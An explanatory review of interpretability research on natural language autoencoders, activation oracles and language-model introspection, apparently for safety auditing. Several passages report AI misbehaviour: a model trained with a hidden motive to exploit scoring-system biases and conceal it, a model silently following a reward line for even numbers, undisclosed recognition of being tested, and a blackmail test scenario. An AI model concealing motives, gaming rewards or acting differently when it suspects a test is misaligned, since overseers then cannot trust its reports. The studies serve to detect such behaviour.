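An untrained copy of a language model writes nonsense when it gets an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The verbaliser's first descriptions therefore imitate guesses that Claude made from the texts alone, without seeing the activations.

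In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor tries to reconstruct the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions that led to closer reconstructions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct activations more accurately from the descriptions it gets. A penalty for drifting from the warm-start writing style helps keep the text readable. The formula alone would not do this, since in some early runs without a warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved.

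The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE). It compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

In an invented example, a football report produces the activation (1, 0) and a recipe produces (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each is 0.5. If the reconstructor guesses (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. Anthropic's autoencoders typically reach an FVE of 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning.

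This score does not depend on whether the descriptions are true. If the verbaliser always called the football report "a poem about the sea" and the recipe "a court ruling", the reconstructor could learn which activation goes with each phrase, and the FVE would still be 0.64.

Šekrst and Geld's main objection, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. They compare the autoencoder with an earlier experiment, in which a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the researchers' explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed to California's capital. The autoencoder's score is not a comparable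 check, because the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions that it scores.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor relies on hidden signals in the descriptions' phrasing. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. The reconstructor therefore relies mostly on what the words mean. But a false description such as "a poem about the sea" would also keep its meaning in French, so this test can't detect that it is false.

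### What the descriptions have uncovered

The main evidence for autoencoders comes from investigations where researchers could confirm a description by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply well before it began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

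The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting the descriptions.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also showed a stronger contribution from the earlier answer than from the tool's. The descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the position where the model gave its answer. The researchers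 took this as a sign that the model had detected the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

Edits to descriptions provide more direct evidence. One weakness of the rabbit-to-mouse edit is that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so adding the difference to the activation may just have made that word more likely. Replacing the activation with the edited version, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6. Replacement worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

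A second edit avoids the problem with the word "mouse". The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation at one position in the instructions. After this edit, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't introduce any particular number, so it can't have worked by making a number it introduced more likely.

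Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added vector acts like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the edit shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it contains a belief. The weaker reading seems safer, especially because the behaviour is fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter how often the model picks even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

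### Recognising a test without saying so

Descriptions may also reveal that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. To look for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the verbaliser describe them. A separate model then checked each description for references to a test and flagged the whole transcript if it found even one.

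This method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work (4%), both about designing tests. The researchers treated that rate as roughly the noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations they examined, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on a standard set of coding problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

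Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually believed, so the researchers tested whether the figures changed as expected. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

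Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use. They object that the same pattern would appear if the state tracked artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark. A person can recognise the layout of an exam question in a textbook without thinking they are sitting an exam. The results support the claim that the model often registers test-like features without mentioning them, but it is harder to say whether it concludes that it is being tested.

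The rates are also useful only for comparison, because flagging a transcript on any one of 50 descriptions is an arbitrary rule. In a blackmail scenario, the method found less recognition of being tested than the model had openly written about. The 50 positions covered only a small part of a long response and mostly missed the relevant passage. Even next to that passage, the descriptions didn't mention a test, so the model may have recognized a test in transcripts that weren't flagged.

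### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

Anthropic also tried autoencoders on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI auditor then had to find the common cause of these habits.

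According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of runs when it had access to descriptions but not to the training data. Auditors without an autoencoder succeeded in under 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked the model for a recipe, saw chocolate in the response, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases in scoring systems.

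The result is encouraging for auditors, who can use the description as a lead wherever the motive came from, but it doesn't show that the verbaliser got the motive from the activations. The verbaliser was a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights also held what the model had learned about the invented paper. An activation about chocolate might only have triggered that knowledge. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not their common cause. When the auditor could search the early training data that contained the invented documents, it found the cause easily without any descriptions.

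### How often are the descriptions false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model find and check the claims about the input text in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations. About 64% of claims about general themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details such as quotations.

Most of the false claims were at least related to the subject, so the researchers recommend reading descriptions for their themes. But all these figures are for claims about the input text, and claims about the model's reasoning may be more accurate or less accurate than that.

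Another research group tested how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. They ran Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries Claude wrote. In the first experiment, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, in imitation of the Roman senator Cato. After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run.

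They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries in a way that would be hard to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did. This is probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and praise for Carthage takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, so the verbaliser scores better without it.

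False statements can survive because they may differ from text to text. In the third experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The FVE after this warm start was 0.33, compared with 0.61 after the normal warm start. After reinforcement learning, the two autoencoders were almost equal, at 0.68 and about 0.70.

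Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the finished descriptions on 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit to claims that were partly right. It rated 99.3% of the falsely trained verbaliser's claims as implausible. The researchers prefer "implausible" to "false" because nobody knows exactly what an activation contains. Reinforcement learning had raised this verbaliser's share of plausible claims only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The normal verbaliser's share fell from 21% to 7.6% as training went on.

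The researchers suggest two ways an autoencoder could score so well when so little of its text is true. First, a few true words may be enough. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. An autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, still reached an FVE of 0.67, which gives this explanation some support. The second explanation, which has not been tested, is that Claude's inventions may follow a pattern, with similar texts leading to similar falsehoods. The reconstructor could then learn that pattern, such as a link between football reports and poems about the sea.

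These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to Anthropic's larger models. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the researchers used 20,000 documents, while Anthropic used 100,000 for the same model. The Opus 4.6 verbaliser made far more true claims, even though its autoencoder had a lower FVE of 0.61. Scores for different models aren't strictly comparable, but this is another reason not to treat a high FVE as a sign of accuracy.

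*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether explanations that identify an activation can also separate true accounts from false ones. For each of 40 conversations, it compared the true account with eight rivals. When the rivals described other activations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four claims falsified, it won only 56–64% of the time, where chance is 50%. An account can therefore identify its activation among many others and still contain errors that this comparison often misses.

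### Can training make them more accurate?

Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, finds that ordinary training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. In Anthropic's own tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same, so the increase Chen found probably depends on the model or the measurement.

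Chen's solution, Flow-NLA, replaces the single guess with a distribution of activations that fit the description. In an invented example where each activation is one number, one description fits −1 and +1 equally often. Another fits 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 and +2 one-eighth of the time each. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the normal reward can't distinguish them, but a model of the full distribution can. On three families of open models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

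A simpler approach is to reward true claims directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) did this briefly at the end of training on Qwen3-8B. A judge model rewarded claims that it could verify in the text and penalised those it could show to be false. The descriptions became much more accurate, and most other abilities didn't suffer. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the verbaliser's descriptions became vague and hedged. Even the short version can only correct claims that the judge can check, which excludes most claims about the model's reasoning.

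Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbaliser activations from many layers at once, since a single layer may not contain all the relevant information. This helped it find some hidden words and concepts that appeared mainly in early layers. Longer training made the descriptions better at revealing a hidden word but worse at naming the method behind a mathematical answer or when a book was written, even as reconstruction improved. Information that is valuable to an auditor can contribute little to rebuilding the activation.

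### Activation oracles

An auditor often has a specific question, which the verbaliser's description may not answer. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this method to a much wider range of training examples, hoping that the model would then handle questions unlike any it had seen.

The oracle's prompt contains a question and one or more placeholders. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation $v$ to the oracle's own stream $h$ at an early layer, after scaling it to the same length:

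$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a hidden instruction, such as one telling the assistant to act like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The researchers could take the right answers from the texts and instructions, so nobody had to label the model's internal states.

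The most striking success came from a test based on the game Taboo. Each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had previously seen activations only from the original model. The word wasn't in the prompt, so the oracle couldn't have copied it from there.

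Oracles also detected what further training had taught a model. The researchers ran the same harmless prompt through a model trained to give risky financial advice and through the original model. They subtracted the original's activations from the trained model's and gave the oracle the difference. The oracle's answers helped an auditor identify the subject of the training about as well as an earlier method that needed more tuning. In another test, models had learned facts about invented people. Given only activations from a person's name, the oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly on open models and 35% on Haiku 3.5, while the untrained open models scored about 5%. The oracles recovered some information that wasn't in the prompt, but they answered most questions incorrectly.

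### Recovering the text instead of the state

An oracle can also do well by text inversion, because most of its training rewards recovering nearby words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) showed that a language model that saw only the input text did as well as verbalisers on existing tests, or better.

The paper also proposes a way to check a test. One model is trained to reconstruct the input text from the activation, and another, with no access to activations, answers the test's question from that reconstruction. If the pair does as well as the verbaliser, the test can't show that the verbaliser conveys anything more than the input.

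The oracle can also make its own inferences, so even a correct answer may not reflect what the model concluded. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality might draw that conclusion itself. It would then be right about the user's nationality but would attribute to the model a conclusion it had not reached.

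*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks where recovering the nearby text doesn't help. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three. When asked to predict the result of a calculation before the model gave it, the oracle repeated a few numbers, such as 10 and 12, regardless of the problem. It also couldn't reliably detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user if the written reasoning didn't mention the user.

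The third task used puzzles with a missing piece of information, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases that the model wrote both when the puzzle was complete and when it wasn't, so each phrase had activations from both situations. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing information.

Many answers were also too vague to be wrong. In a sample of 77 answers about a model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, a judge model classed about half as vague or generic. When pushed to be specific, the oracles confidently invented details. Because an oracle is a language model with a great deal of knowledge, it can also answer without using the activations. When asked about topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle sometimes revealed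 more without activations than with them.

### Attempts at repair

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the vagueness to the training questions, which the activations often don't contain enough information to answer. They wrote new questions by cutting a model's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also used five neighbouring layers and strengthened the signal from the activations.

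On a set of tests where 0 means chance, the oracle's score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions produced the largest single gain. The answers became more specific and included fewer invented details. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gain in ability as marginal and say the oracles hallucinate frequently. In many settings, people could learn the same thing by reading the model's reasoning. When the researchers trained an oracle for narrow tasks, it consistently matched linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to activations, but never clearly beat them.

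They also argue that measurement problems partly explain the earlier failure to detect answers changed to please the user. The oracle tends to answer "No" to everything, so its accuracy on a similar task was 50%. But when the researchers ranked cases by how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes", a case of pleasing the user ranked above an ordinary one 83% of the time. The earlier study reported 60% on a comparable measure, but it used only 20 prompts and a larger model, so the disagreement isn't settled. The oracle's leanings may contain a usable signal that a person reading its answers would miss.

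### Smaller translators

Fine-tuning a verbaliser changes a model so much that it may learn to invent descriptions in new ways. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, leave the model unchanged and train only a small adapter, which prepares an activation before it enters the model's prompt. The simplest version multiplies the activation by one number and adds a fixed vector:

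$$f(h)=\alpha h+b$$

For a model with 4,096 numbers in its stream, this means learning just 4,097 values.

The adapter learns from vectors that already have labels. Some come from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a few directions from a large learned dictionary, each with a short description. The researchers made others by taking the activation for "Tell me about" a topic and subtracting the average over many topics. The fixed vector $b$ accounts for about 85% of the improvement in training, even though it is the same for every activation. On its own, $b$ makes the model write a generic description in the right style, and the activation determines what the description is about.

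A larger adapter that could adjust every direction separately identified the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 79% for the simplest adapter and 1% without training. But the larger adapter overfitted badly on sparse autoencoder directions, where adapters with fewer parameters did better.

Pepper and colleagues used a good test of whether a label is right: they asked a model to write texts that fit the label, then measured whether the direction became active on those texts. One direction had the useless official label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", and only 2% of texts written to match it activated the direction. The adapter described the direction as code that responds to events, and 98–100% of texts written to match that description activated it. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the adapter's labels scored 70% overall, while the dataset's labels scored 50% alone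 and 60% with paraphrases.

The adapters could also find unspoken steps in reasoning. To complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", a model may first identify Plato. In 500 such questions, the trained adapter's descriptions included the missing name at least once in 91% of cases, compared with 56% without training. But this counts a mention at any layer or position. Among the questions where both versions worked, the name appeared in only about 4% of the trained adapter's descriptions, so a researcher who didn't already know the answer would have trouble picking it out. The interpreter can also name the author of *The Republic* without the activations, so it could have supplied "Plato" itself, just as an oracle might work out that a user is Irish.

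### Separating reading from guessing

The easiest way to check a claim is to see whether it recurs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true if they appear in descriptions of several neighbouring positions. Asking several times about the same activation also helps. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Repetition filters out random inventions but can't expose a consistent error, such as a verbaliser that always calls football reports poems.

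The reconstructor works less well for detecting false claims. Deleting a false claim from the description should make little difference to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual claims were too noisy to rely on.

A verbaliser can also do better than a reader of the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. It was almost always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the texts. The information must have been in the texts, since the much stronger Opus 4.8 did better from the texts alone. But Qwen3-8B's activations evidently contained clues that it didn't use when it answered directly.

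A stricter check keeps the words the same and changes what came before them, as in the puzzles with missing information. The oracle's answer should change if it reads the state, but can't if it only recovers the words at that position. Bauer and colleagues report that their new oracle improved substantially on such a test. Removing the activations shows how much of an answer comes from the oracle's own knowledge.

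Edits and independent tools provide stronger evidence but take more work. The search for faulty training data and the attribution graph could both have contradicted the descriptions. But an edit checks only the part of a description that it changes.

Translating a model's activations may not be able to answer some questions. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and checked whether its answer changed, which would show that the square had influenced it. A judge then tried to tell from the description of the activations alone whether the square had influenced the answer. Neither longer training nor any of the improvements to the autoencoder helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information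 about what a model would have done with a different prompt. If so, an auditor who wants to know whether a user's hint changed an answer would do better to remove the hint and run the model again.

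## Does a model's account of itself report its state or invent one?

An auditor who wants to know whether a hint changed an answer could also ask the model. This takes no special tools, and the model is better placed to answer than a verbaliser that gets a single activation, because its attention heads can draw on what it computed at every earlier position. But models learned to talk about themselves mostly from text people wrote, and people can be confidently wrong about why they did something.

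### Sincere reasons that are wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. Shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

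Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices from general beliefs about what causes such choices. In some other experiments of theirs, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. If an outsider can explain a choice just as well as the person who made it, that person's explanation is not evidence of inside knowledge, even when it is right.

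Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that it is unreasonable to expect people to pass such tests. The researchers knew about the effect of position because they had compared many shoppers, while each shopper had made only one choice. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people describe fairly accurately what they are attending to at the moment, and go wrong mostly when asked afterwards for causes.

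Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found a starker case in the 1970s. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then picked out matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked about the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. The snowy scene had never reached the left half, but he gave this explanation instead of saying he didn't know. The case shows that people can invent explanations this way, but not how often they do, since few people have had this operation.

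Healthy people do something similar. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these switches. When they missed one, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by naming a feature that only the rejected face had.

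This could be a failure of memory more than of self-knowledge, and the result depends on how the experimenter asks. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. People noticed 80% of the switches for those choices. So the human evidence shows that people will give a reason whether or not they have examined how they chose, but it doesn't show that they have no access to their reasons.

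### How Claude says it adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar gap in a model. The researchers used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two parallel routes. One estimated the rough size of the sum. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

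This account of the mechanism is false, but the study found no sign that Claude was lying, which would require it to have the true account available and give another one instead. Claude learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and to explain addition by predicting explanations, most of which describe the method that schools teach. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the calculation. Claude also produced the sum in one pass through its layers, and the explanation later, one token at a time.

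The example can't settle whether models ever report their state, because the answer to the question is in any arithmetic textbook. A model that never examined its own activations would give the textbook answer, and a model that could examine them might give it too, since it wouldn't need to examine them to answer.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

A better test needs a state that the text doesn't give away. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such states by *concept injection*. He recorded a model's activation just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activation for the same request with other words. The difference is a vector $v$ that stands for "bread". He then added it to the residual stream at one layer during a different conversation:

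$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the injection's strength. In this conversation, the experimenter explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The text is identical with and without an injection, so a model that only reads the text can only guess.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect anything. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it named the concept, because a model that had already named the concept could have inferred the injection from its own words, such as repeated mentions of bread.

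Injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model, at strengths of 2 and 4. In later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising an injected thought, or recognised it only after writing the word. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked better than other words. Explaining the set-up to the model also helped. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested that it had noticed the injection in 2 of 50 trials.

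Even successful answers contained claims that nobody could check. After Lindsey injected a vector for text in capitals, Opus 4.1 correctly reported a thought related to loudness or shouting, and added that the thought was overly intense and stood out unnaturally. The experiment confirms the injection and its subject, but the description of how it felt may be embellishment.

A second experiment tested whether models consult their earlier states when they aren't asked to introspect. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but he wrote the answer himself, for example "bread" after a sentence unrelated to bread. When he then asked whether the model had meant to say it, models usually said it was an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before the answer, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant to say the word. Injecting the vector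 after the answer had no such effect. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have checked the word against something it had computed earlier.

After accepting the word, Opus 4.1 also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Its reply combined a judgement that depended on the model's earlier state with an explanation that had no basis in that state. Johansson and Hall's participants also explained a choice they hadn't made. In their case the experimenters had swapped the photograph, whereas Lindsey altered the model's record of its intention.

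This test worked best slightly more than halfway through the model and didn't work at the depth that was best for reporting injected thoughts. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for different kinds of self-report. A model that passes one of these tests may therefore fail another.

### Does the model detect the concept or only a disturbance?

A model that reports "I detect an injected thought about bread" is making two claims, that a thought was injected and that it was about bread. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested these claims separately on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Neither model claimed to detect anything in the trials without an injection. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. But the share in which they named the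 right concept never exceeded 13.9% for Qwen or 12.9% for Llama.

The wrong guesses were very similar. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Excluding "apple", the guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected, and they had no evident connection with them.

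The researchers then tried to change detection and naming separately. When they began the conversation with the model saying the concept word unprompted ("Bread." instead of "Ok."), correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection stayed about the same, but the model mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, and right ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

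Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess which concept was injected. In their view, a model correctly guesses "bread" because the injection makes it more likely to talk about bread, not because it recognizes the concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people correctly sense that something happened but make up what it was.

The apples are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they come only from the trials in which the model failed to identify the concept, and so don't show how it succeeded in the others. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could recover some of the content. They injected one of nine concepts into an earlier part of the conversation and measured how much information the model's choice among the nine gave about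 which one it was. The choice carried 0.61 bits, and 1.05 bits after the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Perfect identification would carry $\log_2 9\approx3.17$ bits if the concepts were equally common, so the model recovered up to about a third of the available information. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a concept more probable without the model recognising it as injected, and that this experiment doesn't clearly distinguish that effect from recognition.

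Detection also depends on the content in one sense, because models detect some vectors much more easily than others. Lindsey had to inject random vectors much more strongly before Opus 4.1 detected any, and it then reported 9 of 100. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models which of ten positions contained an injection. Three models did better than chance with concept vectors but worse than chance with random vectors of the same size, so they weren't simply detecting the size of the disturbance.

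Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. They found a group of internal features, which they call gates, that promote the answer "No" by default. Other features, just after the injected layer, suppress the gates when activations move in particular directions. Some of these are tied to a subject, such as geological terms for "granite", but many are general. When the researchers reset 200 gates to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from about 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model named the concept when made to guess fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting and naming therefore rely on largely separate parts of the model, as Lederman and Mahowald's results also suggest.

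So "content-agnostic" describes what these models can usually report better than it describes the mechanism. Gemma's response to an injection depends on the injection's direction, but by the time the signal reaches the gates, it only pushes the answer toward "yes" or "no". If a model like this says "I notice something unusual", an auditor can treat that as a somewhat reliable warning, but should treat anything the model says about the cause as a guess until other evidence confirms it.

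### A yes can come from the injection itself

An injection might also make a model say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this by asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers from Opus 4.1. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that this bias explained the entire shift toward "Yes" on the introspection question in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They compared how far an injection raised the score of "Yes" over "No" on that question and on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were practically equal, with a correlation of 0.999.

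Lederman and Mahowald found a subtler version of this problem in Qwen. At many layers, an injection made the model as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself, so they concentrated on layers where this happened less often. At one of their better settings, Qwen said that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of coherent trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the real question more often than to any of these, so some sensitivity to injections remains after allowing for the bias toward yes, but the raw detection rates overstate it.

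A model's answer isn't reliable when it denies an injection, either. In the trials where Qwen and Llama did so, the logit lens often showed that the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were 10 to 1,000 times what they were without an injection, before later layers suppressed "yes". Macar and colleagues theorized that the training that teaches models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts, so they removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations. At a strength of 2, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0 to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% using only their document about AI introspection, with 0.6% more false alarms. A model's failure to report its state may therefore reflect how its developers taught it to talk about itself.

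One way to avoid the bias is to ask where the injection was, since a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help a model answer that. Hahami and colleagues gave models several numbered sentences, injected a vector into the activations of one of them, and asked which one. Llama-3.1-8B, which had shown no sensitivity in the yes-or-no test, picked the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time at its best setting.

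In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked how much self-knowledge this task requires. They tested OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers published copies from every stage of training, using nine sentences. To compare with the model's own answers, they trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activation at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. After 8.4 billion tokens, early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of the base model's training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

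Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels. This can't be evidence of self-knowledge, because the network hasn't learned anything. Its attention heads spread traces of the injection to later positions, where a probe can detect them. A trained model that locates an injection may have learned only to put an obvious trace into words. That is still a report of its state in a narrow sense, since the sentences alone don't reveal the answer, but it gives little reason to expect that the same model could describe how it adds or why it chose a diagnosis.

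The model's score also depended on the set-up. It fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected the vector after layer 6 instead of layer 0. Half of their trials used random vectors, so the model must have got at least 79% of those right to score 89.6% overall. The models in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* did worse than chance on random vectors. The two results may not conflict, because the experiments used different models and settings, but neither describes language models in general.

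### Which states can a model report?

Injection experiments test whether a report depends on a state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also tested which part of the state the report depends on. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was prominent in the Jacobian lens, and the model's answer was "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the lens direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the answer changed to "Rugby".

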